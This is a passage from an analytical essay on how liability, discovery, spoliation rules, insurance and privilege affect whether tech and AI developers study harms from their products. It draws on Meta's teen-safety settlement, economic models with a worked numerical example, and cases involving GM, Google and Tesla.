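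Meta announced that settlement on August 26, eight days after California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had begun their own trial against it in Oakland. In June the judge there, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to resolve the states' claims before trial, partly because the two sides disagreed about what Meta knew of users under 13. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar limits and payments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

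Nobody outside Meta can say how much of this money it paid because of its research. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought Meta had settled because of both the "devastating evidence" at the trial and a bill pending in California. The losses in New Mexico must have mattered too. The District of Columbia also settled, so a jury there will probably never see the four documents.

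The settlement provides for research, mostly by people outside Meta. Meta says it will establish an independent foundation to study social media and will share the data of users who consent, according to Bracy in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. Tennessee can spend part of its money on research into children's mental health. The main terms, as the parties and the press have described them, do not require Meta to continue its own studies of harm. An outside foundation is at best a partial substitute, because teenagers who agree to share their data may not be typical, and only Meta can change Instagram for half of a group of users and compare them with the other half.

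An independent auditor with access to raw data, internal documents and staff will also check whether Meta keeps its promises. JURIST describes this material as nonprivileged, so if Meta's lawyers supervise a study closely enough for privilege to cover it, the auditor may not see it either. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, though JURIST says the public will get summaries.

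### Will companies stop studying harm?

After the March verdicts, several commentators predicted that companies would stop looking for harm. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that AI developers may also become less willing to study their users if courts treat the results as liabilities.

The documented evidence of a retreat is older than the verdicts. Zuckerberg asked his question in 2021, and the lawyers' advice in the District of Columbia case dates from 2022 and 2023. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, in September 2022, and in August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool outside researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms. Its motives for both decisions are uncertain. Meta was short of money by its own standards in late 2022 and cut 11,000 jobs that November,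 so it might have disbanded the team anyway.

It is plausible, though still a prediction, that the verdicts will discourage companies from studying their users, since Meta's lawyers were already trying to block research when a trial was only a prospect. But a company that decides to stop such research should also consider its competitors. YouTube, TikTok and Snap face many of the same lawsuits as Meta, and the Los Angeles jury found YouTube liable too. It assigned YouTube only 30% of the responsibility, which might reflect weaker evidence about what YouTube knew, or just that Instagram did K.G.M. more harm.

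AI developers kept publishing such research after the first lawsuits arrived. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most also tended to be lonelier. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI published this estimate voluntarily, and a plaintiff could use it as very clear evidence that the company knew of the danger. But no jury had yet punished Meta, and OpenAI might be more cautious now.

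The settlement also gives AI developers a reason to do more research. Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children and teenagers. A developer can't set sensible limits for 14-year-olds without finding out how its product affects them.

An AI developer would probably keep red-teaming its model, because it needs the results to stop people from misusing the model and would quickly notice if they were missing. Studies like Project Mercury are easier to give up, because a company can sell a chat assistant for years without asking whether its users would feel better if they stopped using it.

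## When a firm gains by not testing: a worked model

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a firm will pay to look for faults in its own products or conduct. In their models, firms test too little if testing makes them more likely to have to pay for a fault, and higher penalties can reduce testing further.

### What the economists showed

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a firm that does not know how dangerous its activity is but can pay a fixed price to find out. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm it causes, so the information is worth as much to the firm as to society, and the firm buys the right amount. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell found that the outcome under negligence depends on the details of the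 rule. For example, if a court asks whether a reasonable developer would have tested, skipping the test is itself careless. If the court asks only whether the developer took the care that its own knowledge called for, a developer that knows nothing can take no precautions and still avoid liability.

Shavell assumed that firms are neutral about risk, so they treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $1 million. He also assumed that looking for a danger does not raise the chance that the firm will have to pay for it, which is doubtful for any firm whose files plaintiffs can obtain through legal discovery.

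In the United States a corporation can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit at work, even against orders. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined firms whose monitoring deters some of these crimes but also helps prosecutors discover the rest. Suppose a bank's staff commit ten frauds a year, prosecutors discover 20% of them, and the fine is $5 million for each one discovered, so the bank expects to pay $10 million. If the bank monitors its staff, the frauds fall to six, but prosecutors discover 40% of them and the bank expects to pay $12 million. Doubling the fine raises these sums to $20 million and $24 million, which gives the bank even more reason not to monitor. Arlen proposed making the fine depend on how much monitoring the company had done.

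Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, applied similar reasoning to companies that check their own pollution. One of their examples is the brewer Coors, which found during a costly review of its Colorado operations that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known of the violations otherwise, but it used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

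In their model, a firm cannot fix a problem until it has investigated. An investigation always finds the problem, a fix removes all the harm, and the regulator is more likely to discover an unfixed problem if the firm has investigated. A single fine therefore can't give firms the right incentive both to investigate and to fix what they find. Suppose the harm is 100 and the regulator discovers 70% of unfixed problems at firms that have investigated but only 30% at firms that haven't. A firm that has found a problem will make the right decision about fixing it only if the fine it expects equals the harm, so the fine has to be about 143 (0.7 × 143 ≈ 100). But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only about 43 (0.3 × 143) for the same problem, so finding and fixing it saves the firm much less than the 100 it saves society.

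Investigation also adds a cost for the firm if it turns up a problem that would cost more to fix than the harm it causes, because the expected fine for leaving that problem alone rises from 43 to 100. Negligence law removes this added cost, because leaving such a problem alone is not careless. The gap between 100 and 43 remains, so firms still investigate too little.

A duty to reveal results can discourage testing even without fines. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers a seller that can test its product for free and buyers who cannot tell whether it has. Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they know is good, 40 for one they know is bad, and 70 if they think the two are equally likely. If the seller may keep its results to itself, buyers assume that a silent seller's product is bad, because the seller would have published a good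 result. They pay only 40, so the seller tests and publishes any good result. If the law requires the seller to publish every result, buyers take silence to mean that it did not test, and they pay 70. Testing would bring either 100 or 40, which also averages 70, so the seller gains nothing from testing and even the smallest cost would deter it. If it doesn't test, buyers know less than they would without the law.

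Most tests cost something, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that this cost varies between firms in ways buyers can't see. A silent firm might be hiding a bad result or might have found the test too expensive, so some firms get away with hiding bad results. Firms still test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news firms publish is worth more than the bad news they hide. Under strict liability, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because firms must compensate injured buyers whatever the buyers knew.

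Discovery also requires a developer to hand over test results, but after an accident and to a jury instead of buyers. If the jury isn't allowed to hold a missing test against the developer, the developer is in the same position as the seller who stays silent and still gets 70.

### The choice under ordinary discovery

Suppose the maker of the medicines assistant has not yet run its 200 conversations. The numbers are hypothetical, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

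The assistant has a dangerous defect with probability 0.2. If the developer releases a defective assistant without repairing it, users suffer harm of 100. A test costs 1 and always gives the right answer. A repair costs 10 if new instructions are enough and 60 if the model needs retraining. The two repair costs are equally likely, and the developer can learn which one applies only by testing. It cannot repair a defect it has not found.

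If the developer has no record of the defect, the injured users recover their losses with probability 0.3. If it has a record of the defect and did not fix it, they recover with probability 0.7, and they get 200 because the jury adds punitive damages.

It is easiest to start at the end. Once the developer has found a defect, leaving it alone costs 0.7 × 200 = 140 on average. The most expensive repair costs 60, so the developer always repairs. The average repair costs 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35, and the developer needs one with probability 0.2. The two options therefore cost it:

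Testing: 1 + 0.2 × 35 = 8

Not testing: 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

The developer saves 2 by not testing. Society bears an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, when it could have borne 8. (Damages do not count towards society's total, because they only move money from the developer to the people it injured.)

In this example the developer never pays the 140, because if it tests, it repairs any defect it finds, and no record of an unrepaired defect reaches a jury. The threat of such a record still matters because it forces the developer to make the expensive repair. Without a test, each defect costs the developer 30 in expected damages. Finding a defect with a cheap repair saves it 20, and finding one with an expensive repair costs it an extra 30. Each happens with probability 0.1, so on average the developer gains 2 from cheap repairs, loses 3 on expensive ones and pays 1 for the test.

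### Three other rules

Suppose lawyers arrange the test and privilege keeps the report from the plaintiffs, who then recover as though there were no record. Leaving a defect alone now costs the developer 0.3 × 100 = 30. It will pay 10 for a repair but not 60, so testing costs it:

1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30) = 5

This is less than 6, so the developer tests. The users still suffer the full harm from the defects that it leaves alone, and society's cost is:

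1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 12

Privilege therefore reduces the loss that society bears from 20 to 12. But one time in ten, the developer now releases an assistant that it knows is dangerous.

A court could instead treat a missing test like a damning record. If the developer does not test and somebody is hurt, the plaintiffs recover 200 with probability 0.7. Not testing then costs the developer an expected 0.2 × 0.7 × 200 = 28, while testing and repairing still costs 8. The developer therefore tests and makes both kinds of repair, so the total cost to society is 8.

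Strict liability has the same effect if everyone who suffers harm receives full compensation. Not testing costs the developer 0.2 × 100 = 20. Leaving a known defect alone costs 100, which is more than either repair, so the developer repairs any defect it finds and testing costs 8, as before.

| Rule | Firm's cost without a test | Firm's cost with a test | What the firm does | Society's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
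| Ordinary discovery | 6 | 8 | Does not test | 20 |
| Privileged test | 6 | 5 | Tests, but makes only the cheap repair | 12 |
| Missing test treated like a damning record | 28 | 8 | Tests and always repairs | 8 |
| Strict liability with certain recovery | 20 | 8 | Tests and always repairs | 8 |

The last two rules give different results if the test is expensive. If it cost 15, testing and repairing would cost 15 + 7 = 22, and society would do better to accept the expected harm of 20. Under strict liability, the developer would compare the same two numbers and skip the test. Under the missing-test rule, the developer would compare 22 with 28 and run the test even though it wasn't worth the cost.

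Strict liability with certain recovery is the better rule in theory, but no court can guarantee recovery. Some injured users never connect their injury with the product, some cannot find a lawyer, and some cannot prove what caused the harm. The 0.3 in the example stands for all these failures, and switching from negligence to strict liability would remove only some of them.

### Where the incentive disappears

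Under ordinary discovery, the developer tests if not testing would cost it more than 8. Not testing costs 20q, where q is the probability that plaintiffs recover without a record, so the developer tests if q exceeds 0.4. In the example q is 0.3, so fairly modest help for plaintiffs would be enough to make the developer test.

This probability likely varies a good deal between harms. When a user dies after a chat assistant states a lethal dose, the stored conversation is strong evidence, so q may well be above 0.4. It is probably far lower for a slow harm such as loneliness, which no single conversation explains. If so, a developer would gain most by not studying the harms that outsiders find hardest to prove.

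The cost of retraining matters as much as q. If retraining cost R instead of 60, testing would cost 2 + 0.1R, and the developer would test if R were below 40. Research that makes models cheaper to fix may therefore lead to more testing, even if the law doesn't change.

Some changes that sound helpful would not lead the developer to test. If the government paid for the test, testing would still cost the developer 7, against 6 for not testing. Abolishing punitive damages would reduce the cost of leaving a known defect unrepaired from 140 to 70. But 70 is still more than 60, so the developer would still have to make either repair and would not test. The developer would test only if that cost fell below 40, and it would then leave the expensive defects unrepaired.

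A higher chance of a defect also doesn't lead the developer to test. If the probability is 0.5 instead of 0.2, not testing costs 15 and testing costs 1 + 0.5 × 35 = 18.5, so the saving from not testing grows from 2 to 3.5. A developer that already suspects a defect therefore has more reason not to look for it. Under privilege, a higher probability favors testing instead, and the developer tests if it thinks the chance of a defect is above 0.1.

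### How harsh the penalty for not testing has to be

Treating a missing test the same as a damning record is harsher than necessary. Under that rule, an untested defect costs the developer 140, although any cost above 40 would lead it to test. If the missing test instead raised the plaintiffs' chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 and left damages at 100, not testing would cost 10 and the developer would still choose to test.

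Pfaff and Sanchirico found that a firm should ideally expect to pay exactly the harm, whether or not it has looked. In the example, a developer with a record should pay about 143 when it loses, and one without a record should pay about 333, because plaintiffs win against it less often (0.3 × 333 ≈ 100). The ordinary rule reverses this order, charging 200 to the developer that looked and 100 to the one that did not.

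A regulator often cannot tell whether a firm has investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three signs that it could use. The oddest is the way the regulator caught the firm. Suppose it catches 30% of the polluters that investigated and 15% of those that did not. It finds an incriminating document in 70% of its cases against polluters that investigated and in 20% of its cases against the others. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, the expected fine is:

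With an investigation: 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm

Without one: 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm

The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but that figure doesn't fit the calculations. An incriminating document earns the firm a much lower fine because it is a sign that the firm looked. A jury would probably find this bizarre, although the logic is sound.

They next suggest fining firms less if they report what they find, which works only if the reports are honest. A firm might confess to a small problem to distract the regulator from a large one. Their last suggestion, which they call inverse negligence, is an extra fine for harm from any defect the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This comes closest to the missing-test rule. In the example, both repairs cost less than the harm they prevent, so the extra fine would apply to every untested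 defect. But somebody has to estimate what a repair would have cost, and the firm knows far more about that than the regulator.

*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) offers some support for judging firms by what is in their files. It studies firms that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause and that have private suspicions about their products before they investigate. Poggi and Strulovici show that the penalty needs to depend only on the evidence a firm had gathered by the time damage occurred, so a court would not also have to ask the firm to report its suspicions beforehand.

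### What the example leaves out

Real tests miss things, and this weakens the missing-test rule more than it weakens strict liability. Let s be the share of defects that a test catches, and suppose a clean report protects the developer as well as having no record did under ordinary discovery, so each missed defect costs it 30. Testing then costs:

1 + 0.2 × (35s + 30(1 − s)) = 7 + s

Because s raises the developer's total cost, its cheapest choice is a test that catches nothing. With such a test, the developer avoids the penalty for not testing and finds no defects it would have to repair, while society is worse off than before by the price of the test. A missing-test rule therefore needs a standard for what counts as a test. Under strict liability with certain recovery, a missed defect costs the developer 100 and its total cost is 21 − 13s, so it wants the best test it can find.

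Letting companies choose the test also affects how informative the result is. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers decide what information to produce and disclose, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. They were studying sales, but a developer worried about lawsuits would also have a reason to prefer a pass certificate to six transcripts and a failure rate.

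Leaks threaten the privilege result in particular. If a leaked report costs the developer as much as an ordinary record, and a report leaks with probability l, leaving a known defect alone costs 30 + 110l instead of 30. The developer stops testing when this cost passes 40, which happens when l is about 9%. After Frances Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers might reasonably have put the chance higher than that. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that fear of a whistle-blower can lead to too little testing even under strict liability, if nobody could have known of the harm until some consumers had suffered it. But Lee also finds that a seller may secretly test too much so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices.

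Customers can give the developer the missing reason to test. Under ordinary discovery, the developer gains only 2 by not testing, so it would test if a safer assistant raised its profit by more than 2. It would also test if each accident cost it more than 10 in lost business, whether or not anyone sued. A company that sells to hospitals might easily lose that much after a death. The effect is weaker if buyers never learn which product caused the harm, which is also when plaintiffs are least likely to win.

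A small company may not have 100 to lose. Under strict liability, a developer with assets of A risks only A, and when A is fairly small, it tests only if A is more than about 20. Even then, it will leave a defect alone if the repair costs more than the developer's assets.

Insurance can have a similar effect on a company that could pay. Before the test, a fairly priced policy that covered the whole expected harm would cost 20. After the test, the developer would pay 8 on average but would have a one-in-ten chance of paying 61. Few companies would pay an extra 12 to avoid that risk. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when the difference in cost is smaller, a cautious firm may prefer to buy insurance and not test, even if the information is free.

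Finally, a test may cost a developer far more than its engineers' time. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) assumes that every dollar a firm spends looking for harm is one it can't spend on making its product succeed. If a delayed release raised the true cost of the test from 1 to 3, privilege would no longer be enough to make the firm test, because testing would cost 7 and not testing 6. The missing-test rule and strict liability would still work. In a race where the winner takes the whole market, Figueroa and colleagues find that each firm looks for harm less than a monopolist would, though several firms together may look more.

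Figueroa and colleagues also show that a regulator can create the same problem as a court. Regulators usually need proof of harm before they can impose a fine. If a regulator lets products stay on sale when their safety is unknown, revealing a danger only gets the firm fined. If the regulator can instead ban a product without proof, the firm has a reason to investigate, since evidence that the harm is modest may keep the product on sale. But the regulator will then sometimes ban a product that would have done more good than harm.

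## What happens to a developer that does not look or keeps no records

The developer in the worked example saved money by not testing because the court ignored the missing test. Real courts take some notice of a missing test, and they have ways to deal with a company that avoids confirming what it suspects or deletes what its staff have written. But judges have been much harder on companies that hid or destroyed records than on companies that never made any.

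### Skipping the test

Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court treats a company as knowing whatever a competent expert in its position would have found out. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and died of the diseases it caused. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers, holding that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, keep up with research and test its own products. The asbestos companies had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them, so their ignorance was no defence.

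A developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors also skipped the test. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply a 1932 case about a tugboat to AI developers. The tug had no working radio receiver, and neither did most other tugs, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. The judge, Learned Hand, later put the same reasoning into his formula for negligence.

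The family suing over the medicines assistant would still have to show what the missing test would have found. An expert who has the weights can run that test afterwards. Suppose the assistant fails in 3% of conversations in which a user presses for a higher dose. A test of n such conversations would miss the fault with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 54% for 20 conversations but only 5% for 100. The expert could therefore say that even a modest test would almost certainly have caught it. The developer would reply that people can misuse a chat assistant in countless ways and that nobody had thought of this one. A jury is unlikely to believe that about a product that answers questions about medicines, though the reply would be stronger if the harm were loneliness.

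Constructive knowledge is also limited to what anyone could have known. Florida judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out. A developer would not be liable there for failing to use a method of interpreting models that nobody had yet invented. This is fair to the company, but it gives the industry little reason to invent such methods.

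Many courts, including some in Florida, consider a failure to test as part of a claim for defective design or failure to warn, not as a separate wrong. A developer that did not test therefore owes no more compensation than it would owe for the defect alone.

Failing to look can occasionally lead to punitive damages. In 1985 a California appeals court upheld $1 million in punitive damages, down from the jury's $10 million, against a Johnson & Johnson company whose tampons had given a woman toxic shock syndrome. The evidence was that the company had tested the product inadequately and had not followed up customers' complaints of infections. Those complaints gave the company a reason to look, and a developer that has received no complaints and written down no suspicions would be much harder to punish.

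### Choosing not to know

Some claims require proof that the defendant actually knew something, but a court may accept wilful blindness instead. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant in that case met both conditions. It was a Hong Kong company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer that it was a copy.

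An AI developer could often avoid falling under this rule. In the worked example, the developer put the chance of a defect at 20%, which is not a high probability. If it had put the chance at 80%, the rule could apply, but the plaintiffs would have to prove what it believed. The best proof would be a message in which somebody voiced the suspicion or proposed not to check. Mark Zuckerberg's question about whether to stop research into mental health harms is an example, but a company careful enough to avoid testing will probably also avoid writing such a message.

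### General Motors' list of words

In 2008 GM gave employees a presentation on how to write about problems with its cars. It listed dozens of words to avoid, including "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus" but also "safety", "serious", "problem" and "defect". Employees were to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

Some of this was good advice. An engineer who calls a car a deathtrap doesn't tell colleagues what is wrong with it, and gives a lawyer a quote to read to the jury. But US law requires a carmaker to notify the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect. Employees who avoid the words "safety" and "defect" will find it harder to warn the company about such a defect.

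GM was then selling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Its engineers had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue years before the presentation, so the word list can't explain that mistake, though it may have made it harder to correct. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate in 2014, also reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to.

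GM's own investigators could not find the fault because a record was missing. An engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, so they could not work out why older cars failed and newer ones did not. An expert for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, discovered the change by comparing her switch with a new one. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid about $595 million.

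In a consent order with NHTSA that May, GM admitted that it had reported the defect late. It paid $35 million, then the largest penalty the law allowed, and agreed to change how it reviewed safety problems. The penalty was for the late report. The word list broke no law by itself, but NHTSA made the presentation public, and any plaintiff could use it to suggest that GM's mild language concealed something worse.

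### Deleting what exists

A company may normally delete old files under a routine policy. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to keep whatever is relevant, and destroying or losing that material is called spoliation. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act on lost electronic data only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

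A judge can impose heavier sanctions only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then decide the whole case against the company, or tell jurors that they may or must assume the missing data was unfavourable to it. The publishers suing OpenAI want such an instruction about deleted conversations.

A company therefore faces fairly light sanctions for mere carelessness. In *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*, Magistrate Judge Grewal (2016) wrote that the rules on preserving data "do not demand perfection". The car dealer in that case had made no effort to keep its emails, and an outside vendor had automatically deleted its messages from customers. Grewal granted Chrysler's request for sanctions only in part.

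In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory disputes, Google changed the default for its internal chats so that messages were not saved. In later years, many chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When Google had a duty to preserve evidence, it let employees decide which conversations were relevant, and some surviving chats show them asking each other to keep the history off. Google did not end the practice for employees under that duty until February 2023.

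Three federal judges have considered those chats. James Donato, in a suit by the games company Epic over Google's app store, found that Google had intended to keep the messages out of litigation. He told the jurors that they could infer, but did not have to, that the deleted messages would have hurt Google. They found for Epic in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case about Google's search engine without a jury, imposed no sanction because it would not have changed the outcome, but he warned that Google might not escape one next time. Leonie Brinkema did much the same in the government's advertising case in 2025. Google lost all three cases, and in the two without a jury the judges had enough other evidence to rule against it. No one knows how much the deletions hurt Google in the Epic case.

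In 2020 Judge Edward Davila decided a whole case this way when he entered a default against AllRide, a self-driving car company, and two individuals. WeRide, another self-driving car company, had accused AllRide, which was founded by WeRide's former chief executive, of stealing trade secrets. AllRide's email system kept deleting old messages for months after the suit began, including weekly engineering reports that the judge thought "would have offered critical insight", according to Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions*. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) presents the case as a warning about failing to preserve electronic data.

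The duty to preserve probably limits the big AI developers more than most companies. A developer that has faced several lawsuits over self-harm can hardly claim it does not expect another, so it can no longer safely delete its records on that subject. The duty may also cover the weights of a retired model. If a developer erased them after a user's death, the family's expert could not run the test the developer had skipped.

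### Tesla's missing crash data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

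Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot", a package of data showing what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla answered that it could not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how a hacker working for the plaintiffs took minutes to find the data in a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

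The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat Autopilot's defect as proved. She refused both in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial. Tesla had to pay the fees and costs of recovering and testing the data.

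Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to the company, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued from the same data that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

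The jurors also heard a great deal about how Tesla had handled the data. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, who manages Tesla's Autopilot team, testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved it by accident, but he could not explain how. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

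Tesla (2025) argued in its motion for a new trial that this evidence had tainted the verdict. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages after the jury had heard it, but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, and the jurors had other reasons to be angry with Tesla, including its chief executive's claims about Autopilot. But the dispute over the data can't have helped Tesla, and Bloom's finding that the company had not acted deliberately did not keep the dispute out of the trial.

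Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and in July the Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed a brief supporting the company. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

A Florida judge was harsher in another case, over Tesla's own test records. In September and November 2023 he ordered Tesla to produce documents. Tesla said it could not find any of the records, but one of its witnesses later testified that they were easy to find by clicking on hyperlinks. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test records, photographs and videos in July 2025, four days before a sanctions hearing. That October the judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of his orders, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Electrek reported that he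 called Tesla's claim to have found no records "not credible". He could not have enforced an order to produce these records if Tesla had never run the tests.

### When records help the developer

Carmakers often rely on their own logs. In the Benavides case, Tesla used them to show that the car had given McGee one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash, and the jury put two-thirds of the blame on him. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla went into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. Tesla would have had trouble proving that without data from the car.

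An AI developer can defend itself in the same way. If a user falsely claims that the medicines assistant recommended a lethal dose, the stored conversation will disprove the claim. A test report can show that the developer looked for the fault with reasonable care and did not find it. The worked example left out these benefits, which need not be large to change the result. The developer had a four in five chance of a clean report, and would choose to test if that report saved it more than $2.5 million in groundless claims.

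Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation improves safety and lowers a responsible developer's liability. They reason that a US court could treat a respected voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The framework's suggested actions include a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A developer with such a plan on file can show that it met the standard, and Kierans and colleagues think many developers without one may already be breaching their duty.

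Their best evidence comes from nuclear power. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This conclusion rests on expert opinion, not on data about what operators paid. Nuclear operators must also keep extensive safety records as a condition of their licences, so the research compares operators with better and worse records. An AI developer can often choose to keep no records, and the nuclear evidence does not show that this would leave the developer worse off.

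An insurer can ask what a developer has tested. If the developer has tested nothing, the insurer can charge more or refuse cover without waiting for an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. It reports that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. With a 25% discount, a developer paying more than $8 million a year in premiums would save more than the $2 million that the developer in the worked example gained by not testing.

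Insurers also need records to settle claims. Trout and colleagues want policies to require logs, test results and reports of near misses, because otherwise the insurer has little to go on except the customer's own story. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from a larger market.)

Yet the same paper warns that insurers may make the problem worse. An insurer that has to pay a claim wants to limit liability just as much as its customer does, and Trout and colleagues write that "lawyers are sometimes more attractive than safety engineers" for both. Findings about what went wrong then stay secret so they can't be used as evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues point to signs of this in insurance against hacking and see no reason why AI should be different. They urge governments to change the rules on liability and discovery so that companies gain less by hiding or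 destroying what they learn.

Discounts for testing are also mostly a proposal. Trout and colleagues report that insurers now carry most of the risk from AI agents under older policies that neither mention that risk nor charge for it. A developer covered by one of those policies pays the same premium whether it tests or not. If it never runs the test, it has no results to lose, so a judge cannot punish it under Rule 37(e) for losing them, and the injured family has to find the fault itself.

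## Lawyer-client privilege and work product for AI testing

A developer that wants to find faults without giving a future plaintiff the proof can ask its lawyers to order the test. Lawyer-client privilege keeps confidential communications made to get or give legal advice out of discovery. A separate rule largely protects work product, the material a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. If either rule covers the tester's report on the medicines assistant, the developer will have to tell the family's lawyers the report's author, recipients, date and subject, but won't have to let them read it.

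### How a developer sets it up

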